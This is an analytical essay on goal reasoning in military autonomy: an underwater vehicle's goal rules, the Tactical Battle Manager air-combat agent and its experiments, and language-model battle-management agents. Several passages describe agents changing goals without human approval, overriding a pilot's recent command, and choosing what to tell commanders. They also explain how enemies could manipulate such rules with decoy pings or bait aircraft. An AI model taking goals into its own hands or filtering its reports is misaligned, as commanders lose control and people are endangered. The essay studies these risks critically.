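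They tested four methods of choosing the sequence against two simpler agents. The simpler agent that made a plan at the start and never changed it earned the most reward but went over its risk budget. Only one of the four goal-choosing methods stayed within that budget on average, and it earned the second-lowest reward of the six agents.

Wilson and Aha consider this a natural trade-off because a vehicle that keeps out of the way of boats will finish fewer tasks. That is reasonable, but it explains only the one method that avoided risk. The other three gave up reward and still exceeded the risk budget. Five random variations of one mission are too few for a firm conclusion, but the simulated vehicles always knew exactly where the boats were, so changing goals would probably work better in the simulation than at sea.

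### When nobody can correct the machine

Aha argues for goal reasoning on the grounds that the operator is not always reachable and no one can list in advance the right goal for every situation.

The trials did not meet the second condition. The designers had to list the possible situations and the right response to each beforehand so that they could score the vehicle's behaviour. Tests of such machines generally have this problem, because researchers can easily score a vehicle when they already know what it should do, but goal reasoning is mainly meant for situations that nobody thought of.

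The two conditions together create a further difficulty, because self-set goals are most useful when nobody can correct them. An operator with a working link can correct a wrong goal after noticing it, but a vehicle that is out of contact for weeks may pursue the wrong goal for that whole time. This difficulty is an inference from Aha's argument, not a result he reports.

How much this matters depends on what the vehicle can do while it is out of contact. A vehicle that retreats by mistake loses time but can go back, whereas a mistaken attack can't be undone. The method works equally well for attacks. In one of ARTUE's simulated missions, a ship was identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacked, and the software added the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. A navy could reasonably let an out-of-contact vehicle adopt goals such as retreating or waiting, but require a person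 to approve any goal that involves force.

It could also impose constraints that apply regardless of the current goal, such as staying inside a given area. However, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* points out that such constraints prevent bad outcomes but don't ensure progress. For example, a vehicle could wait at its safe point for a month without violating any of them.

Contacting the operator could also be one of the vehicle's goals. In 2013 Aha and several colleagues considered what a vehicle should do if a ship stopped in the area where it was taking measurements. If the ship was friendly, the vehicle might surface and ask it to move. In open waters, it might abandon its work and notify the operator. In unfriendly waters, it might stop and go silent. The right choice depends on whose ship it is and whose waters it is in, which sonar alone may not reveal. Going silent would also cut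 the vehicle off from its operator in unfriendly waters, where a mistake would do the most harm and the operator's advice would be most valuable.

### False alarms, wrong explanations and deception

None of the failures in this part occurred in the laboratory's trials. They are inferences from how the software works.

False discrepancies come from expectations that are too strict. Because of currents, drifting position estimates and noisy sensors, a vehicle almost never observes exactly what its plan predicted. The researchers therefore had the laboratory's planner predict wide ranges of values, which worked on short missions in calm water. But suppose a vehicle compares observations with expectations once a second and raises one false discrepancy in every 100,000 comparisons. A half-hour trial would almost certainly produce none, while a week at sea would produce about six. Wider ranges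 would reduce that number, but the vehicle would also miss some real problems.

A false discrepancy does no harm if the software explains it correctly and no new goal follows. A wrong explanation is more dangerous because it leads directly to a wrong goal. Fishing boats use active sonar to find fish, and friendly warships use it to find submarines, so a ping is weak evidence of hostility. Silence is also weak evidence of safety, because a hostile boat might switch off its sonar to listen. The vehicle would then infer that the boat had left and would return to the area.

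An enemy who learned that pings make the vehicle retreat could use this rule to control it without breaking into its software. He could anchor a cheap device in the minefield that emits pings whenever it detects the vehicle. If the safe point is a kilometre away, each retreat and return takes nearly 17 minutes at top speed, so fourteen of them would use up almost all of a four-hour mission. The mines would stay undiscovered, and if the vehicle did not report the interruptions clearly, its operators might send ships through water it had never surveyed. The enemy could also observe where the vehicle circles during a retreat and put a net there.

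The law of war allows ruses of this kind. They can fool people too, but the captain of a minehunter would probably become suspicious after the third false alarm. The vehicle's rules, as Aha describes them, evaluate only the current state, so the tenth burst of pings would have the same effect as the first. If a navy installed the same rules in a hundred vehicles, an enemy that discovered the trick could use it against all of them.

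Designers could make the vehicle harder to fool by limiting the number of retreats, requiring a second sign of hostility, or varying the safe point. Each of these has a drawback. For example, a vehicle that ignores the fourth burst of pings might be ignoring a real attacker. Designers also can't fully test such defences in advance, since an enemy will look for a signal they did not consider.

The rule would be much more dangerous if it led to an attack. An enemy could then put a pinging device near a fishing boat to make the vehicle attack it. If the vehicle sank the boat, the people who had approved pings as sufficient evidence for an attack would bear much of the responsibility, because they could have foreseen that civilian vessels use sonar.

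### Naval autonomy in 2025 and 2026

The US Navy now plans for the loss of communications that Aha had in mind. Its chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said in February 2026 that "communications will be disrupted," according to Janes. The same month, the Navy asked companies for proposals for NEREUS, a network that would relay acoustic messages among underwater vehicles and sensors. *Forward…from the Seaweb* (Strachan, 2026) traces the idea to Seaweb, an earlier Navy network tested in about fifty experiments at sea, and says it is unclear what has become of the NEREUS request.

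Better links would let operators correct more of a vehicle's mistakes. But Strachan also expects that such networks could eventually pass targeting data to groups of decoys and armed underwater vehicles, which would need positive identification of targets and clear command authority. Navies already try to manipulate what an opponent's sensors detect, and decoys are one way to do it.

Vehicles are also getting closer to armed missions. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) reports that underwater vehicles launched from an uncrewed boat made repeated simulated attacks on surface targets during an exercise off California in October 2026. The shipbuilder HII advertises software that can redirect vehicles "as mission priorities change" and keep coordinating them when some lose contact. This is goal reasoning if the software changes the priorities,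 but ordinary tasking if a person does.

Language models are now used in this field too, so far mostly as planners. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans a new route after a confirmed fault but does not change the mission's objective. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) used language models to assess, plan and carry out missions in simulation, and an operator could take part in the planning and execution. According to Marine Technology Magazine (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has called for a broader, plain-language system to task and coordinate autonomous vehicles across a fleet, as part of a $100 million challenge. Such a system would have to interpret orders that its designers never saw, which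 the Iver2's rules could not do.

In October 2026 an American carrier strike group also took along an uncrewed surface vessel, the first to do so. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* discusses what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost. The vessel could return to port, hold its position, look for another ship to take over or carry on with its last orders. Officers can choose one of these before it sails or leave the choice to software. In both cases, if the vessel takes a lost link to mean that the ship is lost, an enemy could change the vessel's goal just by jamming the link.

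## The Tactical Battle Manager: an air combat agent that selects its own objectives

The Naval Research Laboratory, which gave the underwater vehicle its goal rules, also built the Tactical Battle Manager, an agent that controls uncrewed aircraft in simulated air combat. The agent can change its objective mid-engagement, for example by dropping one target to pursue another. The laboratory started the project in 2013 and worked on it with the company Knexus Research. Their main experiment dates from 2017 and took place entirely in a simulator.

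The designers intended the agent as a wingman, an aircraft that accompanies and supports a lead pilot. It specializes in combat beyond visual range, in which opposing teams may start more than 100 kilometres apart and fire radar-guided missiles with a range of about 50 kilometres. The designers again had lost communications in mind, but also the brevity of orders in the air. Justin Karneeb, an engineer on the project, gave C4ISRNET (2017) the example "Take targets three and four". A wingman given this order still has to decide which target to attack first and what to do if a fifth aircraft appears.

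### Goals as lists of numbers

Planning software usually represents a goal as a set of facts that should become true, such as "the survey is complete". The Tactical Battle Manager represents it as a list of numbers. Its designers defined several "desires", which include the aircraft's own safety, a teammate's safety, disrupting the enemy's movements and targeting the enemy aggressively. Each desire is a function that takes the current sensor data s and returns a value between 0 and 1, where a higher value means that the situation satisfies the desire better:

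λᵢ(s) = dᵢ, with 0 ≤ dᵢ ≤ 1

A goal is then a list of preferred values, one for each desire:

g = ⟨pref₁, pref₂, …, prefₘ⟩

To find a plan, the software takes templates from a library that air combat experts wrote. A simple template might be to fly on a heading, fly directly at a target, then fire. The software fills in the headings and targets in several ways and runs each plan through a fast simulation. It picks the plan that leads to desire values closest to those in the goal.

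The following example has three desires, two possible goals and two candidate plans. The numbers are illustrative, as is the use of straight-line distance to measure similarity.

| | Own safety | Teammate's safety | Aggressive targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A: attack | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Goal B: protect | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Plan 1: fly at the enemy and fire | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Plan 2: fall back beside the teammate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

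If the agent has goal A, the distance to plan 1 is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14 and the distance to plan 2 is √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.7²) = 0.90, so it attacks. If it has goal B, with the same aircraft, missiles and enemy, the distances are about 1.00 for plan 1 and 0.14 for plan 2, so it falls back.

The teammate in the second column may be a human pilot. When the agent switches from goal B to goal A, it accepts more danger to that pilot, who may not know about the switch.

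Matching preferred values can also produce odd choices. Suppose a third plan would score 0.9 on all three desires, making it as aggressive as plan 1 and much safer for the team. Its distance from goal A is about 0.64, so the agent would still choose plan 1. Designers can avoid this by counting only shortfalls, or by setting every preferred value high and giving the desires different weights. Aha mentions such weights. But setting them is a moral decision as well as a technical one, because it means deciding how much a teammate's safety is worth compared with a successful attack.

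### When the agent changes its goal

The agent uses a modified version of the underwater vehicle's cycle, with seven detectors that look for discrepancies:

| Detector | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Incoming Missile | A hostile missile appears that the agent did not expect |
| Model Changed | A hostile aircraft changes its plan or its target |
| Flanking Hostile | A hostile aircraft leaves its expected path and gets close to the range at which it can attack |
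| Expectations Violated | The situation as a whole has drifted too far from the prediction |
| Out of Ammo | The aircraft runs out of missiles |
| Low on Fuel | The aircraft runs short of fuel |
| Opportunistic Target | An enemy that the agent is not attacking becomes easy to attack, for example from behind |

Some of these depend on guesses about what the enemy is doing. The software infers whom an aircraft is attacking or fleeing by assuming that the aircraft keeps its target at a steady angle, either ahead or behind. It then labels the aircraft as attacking or evading according to its direction, speed and altitude.

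Air combat experts wrote rules that determine which discrepancies matter. One published pair of rules applies when a hostile aircraft that had been ignoring the agent begins to attack it. The agent changes its goal if the attacker is closer than a set distance and ignores the discrepancy if the attacker is farther away. In other cases, the agent keeps its goal and only looks for a better plan.

Once a rule calls for a new goal, priorities in the mission briefing determine which one the agent adopts. The briefing is a digital version of what pilots hear before a flight. It covers the team's tactics, speeds and weapons, and what intelligence officers believe about the enemy, which may be wrong. If the briefing gives top priority to a particular enemy aircraft, the agent targets that aircraft unless something prevents it, such as the aircraft being out of radar range. In that case, the agent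 adopts a lower-priority goal.

A human command overrides all of this. When the lead pilot sends a new goal, the agent switches to it immediately and, unlike a rebel agent, cannot object.

Karneeb described a more cooperative arrangement to C4ISRNET, in which the agent would recommend a better sub-goal to the pilot and pursue it alone only if the pilot was out of reach. But in the researchers' description of the 2017 software, the rules can change the goal whether or not the pilot is available. The researchers also did not specify how long a pilot's command remains binding. If a pilot orders the agent to stay close and an easy target appears two seconds later, the rules might send it away again, leaving the pilot with very little control. A navy that wanted to use such software would first have to settle how long a command remains binding.

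*NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials* (Parry, 2017) reports Aha's statement, in a press release from the laboratory, that agents of this kind can select goals "that are not pre-programmed". This is true in the limited sense that nobody decides before take-off that the agent will go after, say, the third enemy aircraft in the seventh minute. But people wrote the agent's desires, rules, priorities and plan templates, so an officer could find out beforehand what kinds of goals it might adopt. This puts the agent at the second level of delegation, along with the underwater vehicle.

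### Four aircraft against four

In the 2017 experiment, four aircraft controlled by the Tactical Battle Manager fought four controlled by RIPR, a scripted agent that former fighter pilots helped design. RIPR pursues, attacks and escapes competently, but it follows a fixed tree of conditions and responses.

The two teams started about 45 nautical miles (83 kilometres) apart. The researchers created 100 scenarios by shifting each aircraft at random by up to four nautical miles in each direction. They ran every scenario twice, swapping the teams' positions for the second run so that neither team would benefit from a better start. A run ended when one team had lost all its aircraft or after 20 minutes.

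The Tactical Battle Manager won 165 of the 200 runs, lost 5, and drew 30. It shot down 756 of the 800 aircraft it faced and lost 224 of its own.

The researchers also had the full agent fight ablations, weaker versions of itself that each had one component simplified, to find out how much each component contributed.

| Opponent | What the researchers simplified | Full agent's wins | Opponent's wins |
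|---|---|---|---|
| RIPR | Nothing; a different agent | 165 | 5 |
| Goal manager | It considers only the nearest enemy as a target | 118 | 54 |
| Planner | It flies straight at targets and never flanks them | 106 | 67 |
| Predictor | It produces random expectations | 112 | 50 |
| Behaviour recognizer | It stops working after 15 seconds | 99 | 63 |
| Discrepancy detectors | Only Incoming Missile works | 124 | 53 |
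| All five components | All of the above | 127 | 50 |

Two identical teams should win about equally often, so each of these results means the simplification made the agent worse. Karneeb, Floyd and colleagues (2018) extended the part of the agent that detects and responds to discrepancies, and an ablation study again found that it helped.

### How much changing goals contributed

When the version with all five components simplified fought RIPR, it won 133 runs and lost 23. Most of the full agent's 165-to-5 advantage over RIPR therefore came from something other than the full versions of those components, perhaps the library of expert tactics or the simulation of several plans before choosing one. The full agent did win more often and lose much less, but the improvement from 133 wins to 165 is far smaller than the 165-to-5 score suggests. That improvement also reflects all five components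 together, so it doesn't show how much the agent gained by changing its own goals.

The version with only the missile detector comes closest to testing whether changing goals helps. Aha reports that the full agent changed its goal about five times as often as this version did. The full agent won 124 to 53. However, the detectors also prompt the software to make a new plan for the goal it already has, so the weaker version was slower to adjust its plans as well. The full agent may have won for that reason, so the result is not evidence that agents should choose their own goals.

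The researchers could have tested the point directly with an agent that kept all seven detectors and replanned freely but never changed its original goal. They could also have tested a version that proposed each new goal to a human and waited ten seconds for approval. If this version won nearly as often as the full agent, that would make the argument that combat is too fast for people to set the goals much weaker, at least for this kind of combat. Heavy losses would strengthen the argument.

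Even the frequency of goal changes is hard to interpret. According to Aha, the most common trigger was Expectations Violated, which meant that the agent's prediction had failed. The predictor assumes that every aircraft will keep doing what it is doing and that the agent can see all of them. Both assumptions soon fail in a fight, so in many cases the agent probably reconsidered its goal because its forecast was crude, not because the enemy had done something clever. Reconsidering is still sensible after a bad forecast, but an agent with a better predictor might have needed to do it less often.

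The simulated results may also overstate how well the agent would perform in real combat. The agent tested its plans on a lightweight copy of AFSIM, the military simulator in which the battles took place. Pilots have no such copy of a real enemy's missiles and radars.

An enemy could exploit the rules, much as someone could drive off the underwater vehicle with false pings. The second most common trigger was Opportunistic Target. An enemy who knew this could leave one aircraft apparently exposed, wait for the wingman to turn towards it, and attack the pilot the wingman had been covering. RIPR could not learn from one run to the next, so 200 runs against it did not test the agent against an opponent who studied its habits.

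### What the score left out

The agent's initial goal was to destroy all the opposing aircraft while minimizing its own team's casualties, and the researchers measured success by kills and wins. Those measures are reasonable for comparing two programs but less suitable for deciding whether to have one fly alongside a human pilot. The winning team lost 28 percent of its aircraft, which a commander might accept if all of them were uncrewed. If a person had been flying one of the four aircraft, and losses had been spread evenly across the team, that person would have been shot down in more than a quarter of the runs.

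The score also gave no credit for forcing the enemy to retreat. In air combat beyond visual range, each side tries to destroy the other or make it retreat, and a retreat is enough to satisfy an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7". A team that kept the enemy away for 20 minutes without shooting anyone down would have recorded a draw. Designers who use this score to improve an agent will tend to get one that prefers killing the enemy to driving it away.

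The scenarios contained no civilians. The agent's model of the world includes only friendly and hostile aircraft and missiles, so it has no category for an airliner. The agent also received the positions of aircraft already labeled as opponents, so it never had to identify them itself. Identification would be among the hardest parts of a real wingman's job, and it is the part that the rule of distinction concerns.

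The agent's rule for recognizing an attacker could mistake an airliner for one. The rule labels an aircraft as attacking if it faces its target, flies fast and flies high. An airliner at cruising altitude meets all three conditions whenever it is heading towards the agent, and would be safe only if it had already been identified as not hostile. People have made this mistake too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. An experiment without airliners cannot establish whether the software would do better or worse than that crew.

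The protection of civilians belongs among the fixed limits that apply whatever the current goal is. If it were instead one of the desires, the software would weigh it against the others and might still choose a plan that endangered an airliner because the plan matched the goal well in every other respect. Proportionality allows such weighing only for lawful targets, and no success elsewhere should justify attacking a passenger airliner.

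The mission briefing could contain such limits. Aha told C4ISRNET that a briefing might allow the agent to fire only on targets that its commander had marked beforehand, just as it might for a human pilot. This would protect the airliner as long as the commander marked the right aircraft. It would also stop the agent from firing at unmarked targets of opportunity, although pursuing such targets was one of its main reasons for changing goals.

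### What the fighter pilots reported

The Air Force Research Laboratory connected the agent to a cockpit interface, and fighter pilots then flew simulated missions, each leading one to three aircraft that the agent controlled. Aha reports that the pilots were generally positive about their artificial teammates and thought the agent reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions. Parry adds that expert pilots were positive about trusting the agent with an aircraft under their command.

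Both accounts are qualitative, and neither gives the number of pilots, their ratings or a comparison with human wingmen. They do suggest that experienced pilots can tolerate a wingman that changes its own goals, which was not obvious in advance. The agent's hand-written rules probably helped, since the researchers relied on them partly so that a human teammate would find its behaviour reasonable and predictable. The researchers accepted that these rules tied the agent closely to one kind of combat.

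A lower workload also carries a risk, because a pilot who gives the wingman less attention is less likely to notice that it has adopted a bad goal. Aha argues that agents should make their reasoning visible so that people can trust them as much as they deserve. He cites a study in which an interface that displayed an agent's models and reasoning increased both the operators' awareness of the situation and their trust. But an operator who sees more of an agent's reasoning might well trust it less, and would sometimes be right to do so.

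### Aha's warning

In his 2018 survey of the field, Aha warned that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained." His warning carries some weight because he had led this research for years and hoped to see more of it. He wanted guarantees that an agent's changes of goal would fit the commander's intent, and these would have to hold both when an operator directly supervised the agent and when it acted alone.

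He saw learning as another obstacle, besides the difficulty of predicting every situation, because an agent that learns during its missions changes the models on which any earlier guarantee depended. This is a problem for the Tactical Battle Manager, since Aha also proposed to let it learn about unfamiliar enemy aircraft and missiles as it encountered them. Such learning could help the agent avoid misjudging a new missile's range, but earlier test results may then no longer apply to it.

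Another project in the same survey suggests what a guarantee might look like. The laboratory designed software to control a team of drones and ground robots after a natural disaster, when responders need to find survivors and passable roads. One part chooses the team's goals. Another generates a controller that provably satisfies a formal specification of how each vehicle must behave. The specification is written in a logic that can express the order of events, and it can require, for example, that a vehicle return to base when it runs low on fuel.

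Such a proof holds only as long as the specification does, and the computation becomes impractical for large teams, so the researchers assigned missions to the vehicles first and generated the controllers afterwards. More importantly for a wingman, the proof covers only how a vehicle carries out a goal the software has already chosen. It could show that an aircraft will conduct an attack exactly as specified, but not that the aircraft should be attacking. Proving that as well would require a formal version of the commander's intent, which under Army doctrine should be a short paragraph of ordinary prose.

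Fixed limits, such as an area that the aircraft must not leave, are more realistic. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes a similar approach that the US Air Force tested in April 2026. The programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, evaluated safety rules and extra computing hardware meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. Such limits would prevent some of the worst outcomes, but they would not stop an agent from abandoning its pilot to chase a decoy within the permitted area.

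### Uncrewed wingmen in 2025 and 2026

Aha told C4ISRNET in 2017 that an autonomous wingman would be viable at some point, though only "in a highly constrained manner". Uncrewed wingmen now exist, but judging by public accounts, none chooses its own objectives.

The first two models in the American Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, with an operator at a ground station. The YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first flight, while an operator monitored it and could direct its actions by pushing a button, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*.

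Fighter pilots have also begun to direct such aircraft from their cockpits. In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges describes a training event in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones. Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone in October 2025. A year later, the Air Force demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

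In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's statement in TWZ, its software received a track of the target, and an operator then tasked the aircraft to engage it. A human chose both the goal and the target, so this aircraft had less to decide than the quadcopters near Bakhmut. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator decides on every release. It also quotes a general who said that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves the shot and the aircraft performs the steps that follow.

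The programme is expanding quickly. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts for both models in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November, and the Air Force wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Turkey and Australia have carried out similar firings with their own drones. Rogoway adds that much about the two American designs remains unknown. The lack of public reports that their software chooses its own objectives is therefore only moderate evidence that it cannot.

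The most autonomous flying took place in an experimental aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer it through 27 intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop, 2026). The target was a T-38 training jet playing the enemy. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* describes the agent as spotting and tracking other aircraft and then moving to intercept them, which is what the Air Force hopes to get from its first wingmen. The agent went well beyond the Tactical Battle Manager in using sensor data from a real aircraft in flight, but it did less goal-setting, because the testers gave it the goal of intercepting and it worked out only how to do so.

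The Air Force's rule on weapons does not settle who may choose the goals. Software could comply with it and still decide which enemy to approach, when to leave the pilot's side, or when to switch on a radar that reveals the aircraft's position. Those decisions would determine which targets were within reach and how long the pilot had to think when the software asked for permission to fire. A pilot under attack who sees a single target and a request to shoot still makes the final decision, but in a situation that the software largely created.

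The official promise that an operator will keep control of the aircraft "at all times" also assumes a working link, but the Tactical Battle Manager's designers started from the possibility that the link might fail. If it does and the rule on weapons holds, the aircraft is not allowed to fire but still needs something to do. It could fly home, search for its pilot, or try to draw enemy missiles away from him. Software could reasonably choose among these because none requires a weapon. Commanders would still need to set limits. For example, even an unarmed aircraft could cause a crisis by following a retreating enemy into a neutral country's airspace.

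## Language-model agents that turn a commander's order into goals

A language-model agent, unlike the underwater vehicle and the Tactical Battle Manager, can derive its goals from an order in ordinary English. The US military is now paying companies to build such software, both for directing vehicles and preparing attacks.

### What the Pentagon is building

On 9 January, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that set up seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The project builds on software from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department says that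 Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Commanders choose from options that the agents have prepared.

The strategy favours speed over caution. It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it). It also calls for the newest commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and for officials to remove obstacles in testing and certification. The announcement of Agent Network, however, promises rigorous testing.

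Four days after the strategy, the Defense Innovation Unit and DAWG launched a $100 million prize for an "orchestrator", a program that would let one person direct a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes it as a layer that translates a commander's intent into actions the machines carry out. Companies go through increasingly difficult trials and drop out if they fail one. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose office is backing the prize, said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why."

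Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes instructions that require companies to build an orchestrator that keeps working when its link to the operator comes and goes, and that shows operators realistically what they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control." This is sensible because an officer looking at a screen full of friendly symbols could easily believe she is directing vehicles that lost contact ten minutes ago. The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced, but it will publish the results only after the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

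In February, Scout AI (2026) released a film of a program broadly similar to this, called Fury, running a ground vehicle and several drones in California. The commander described the mission in ordinary language, and Fury drew up a plan, submitted it for approval, and then assigned the tasks. When one drone found the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and worked out the next actions by itself. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that the drones destroyed the target. Because the film shows one successful mission chosen by the company, it can't be used to estimate how often Fury misreads an order.

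Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a person or a machine made a decision. On 8 January, four drones struck three simulated tanks in another Pentagon experiment. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

Davidovic's main example of what agents might take over is Lattice, battle-management software made by the arms company Anduril. Lattice combines data from thousands of sensors into one picture, recommends actions and passes orders to vehicles and weapons. It uses AI, but the same caution applies, because no public evidence shows that a language model is at its core. Even so, Lattice is becoming more important. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that Anduril will lead work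 on the shared data layer of the Army's new command system, using Lattice alongside Palantir's software. If Anduril added a language model to Lattice, the model would reach soldiers through a system they already relied on.

The idea predates language-model agents. Kott's *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), written at the US Army Research Laboratory, predicted that by 2035 to 2050 robots would plan complex tasks from a soldier's general intent, and that software would manage fast battles with little human guidance. Kott expected direct human control to become impossible, or to be limited to deciding whether to take a specific destructive action. The Pentagon now describes something close to this narrower role as keeping commanders in charge.

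### One order, step by step

Davidovic gives the example of a commander who tells an agent that "there's a hostage on one of these trucks" and asks it to find out which. To fill in the details, suppose five trucks are carrying ammunition towards a town, and the agent has three drones and a radar. The commander wants to rescue the hostage and attack the other four trucks, but has ordered only the search.

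| Step | What the agent does | What it decides that the commander did not say |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Takes "these trucks" to mean the five on the main road | Whether a sixth truck that turned off earlier counts, and how sure the answer has to be |
| Split into sub-goals | Tracks every truck and searches for the hostage's blue jacket | That clothing is good enough evidence |
| Assign sensors | Sends a drone each to trucks 1, 2 and 3, and leaves 4 and 5 to the radar | Which trucks no camera will see |
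| Observe | Finds a patch of blue on truck 2; treats a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph as the same vehicle | Which readings to trust and which to merge |
| Reorder | Drops the search and follows truck 2 | That it has answered the question and need not consult anyone |

The agent reports that the hostage is probably on truck 2, and the commander orders an attack on the other trucks. If the hostage was on truck 4, the commander made the final decision, but the mistake began in the third row, where the agent left that truck to a radar that cannot detect people. Telling the commander that no camera had looked at truck 4 would have prevented the mistake, but whether the commander is told also depends on the agent.

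Most of the decisions in the last column are harmless, and commanders don't want to be told about a difference of seven miles per hour. The dangerous decisions are how sure the agent must be and when it may stop looking, because the right choice in each case depends on what the commander will do with the result. An agent that has been told about the planned attack should treat any truck it hasn't seen as one that might hold the hostage. An agent ordered only to find her has little reason to keep checking the other trucks once it has apparently found her. It would therefore help for commanders to give the agent the purpose along with the task, as doctrine calls for with human subordinates.

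An order can sound complete and still leave gaps. A sample order in the instructions for the prize tells vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat, so it's unclear whether an unarmed reconnaissance drone counts, and it doesn't tell the vehicles what to do if a threat crosses. A human crew would fill both gaps from training. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* predicts that the orchestrator will resemble a large language model, and notes that robots need precise, unambiguous tasking. A model that turns an imprecise order into precise instructions has to add the missing details itself.

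### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic expects such agents to do much of the job better than older software, but objects that the features that make them useful also move decisions from people to the machine. People lose normative authority, the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally, and epistemic authority, the right and duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. In the search for the hostage, deciding how much risk to her is acceptable falls under normative authority, and deciding whether truck 4 is safe to attack falls partly under epistemic authority.

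Four features bring this about. The first is initiative, the capacity to act without asking and to decide when to ask. Conventional software consults a person at a fixed point, for example when its confidence falls below 90 percent. An agent might instead carry on with less confidence than usual because it recalls that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last time. Programmers can write a rule about when the agent must ask, but if a language model interprets the rule, the model still determines when the rule applies.

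Interpretation lets the agent make sense of reports that don't fit together, such as a drone video of four vehicles, a patrol's mention of a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request that implies a different number. Older software would average these or discard some, while an agent might infer that the mismatch is itself a clue. But language models are partly random, so it is even harder than with other AI to find out why the agent read the reports as it did.

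Goal-directedness is the ability to set and rearrange sub-goals, as the agent did over sector 7, and in doing so the agent may depart from the commander's intent. Dynamic memory, the last of the four, lets the agent use its past observations and decisions. An agent that marked a sector as low-threat six hours ago may raise the threat level because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. The agent can therefore respond differently to two situations that look the same to an officer, and the officer can't easily tell whether it had relevant information or made a mistake.

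Davidovic needs a standard to reach a verdict from these features. The United Nations draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which people support for different reasons: safety, responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions. Davidovic proposes a minimum that all of them should accept. Human judgement must be a key part of explaining and justifying what happened, in the everyday sense that we would mention it first if someone asked why.

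Data fusion, the combining of reports from many sources, often explains why an attack hit one target and spared another. If an agent does the fusion, the agent's work explains the choice of target, and the humans nearby contribute too little to count as part of the explanation. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use language-model agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. Other uses of agents may be acceptable.

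### Objections and replies

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Participants in international talks on autonomous weapons increasingly accept this as a form of human control. Davidovic replies that a human intention can be so far removed from an outcome that it no longer explains it. This reply is convincing for general-purpose models. The developers of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had trained it to find propane tanks, so their intentions explain much of the outcome, while the developers of a commercial language model probably never thought about hostages on trucks. Testing still matters for responsibility, because whoever approves an agent with a known error rate is answerable for that rate, as with the drones in Ukraine.

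Another objection is that people could watch the agent while it works. Davidovic answers that no one could follow so many decisions at that speed, so the monitoring would have to go through another AI tool, which would do its own interpreting. That is true of complete monitoring, but a commander doesn't need to follow every decision. He or she could ask in a few seconds which trucks no camera has seen, and the answer would have saved the hostage. Knowing which question to ask is harder, but experience with the agent's typical mistakes would help.

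The most common defence of systems like Agent Network is that a human makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this human to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder and that the accused owns the type of gun used, but does not mention a video that gives the accused an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the error comes from the officer's choice of what to report.

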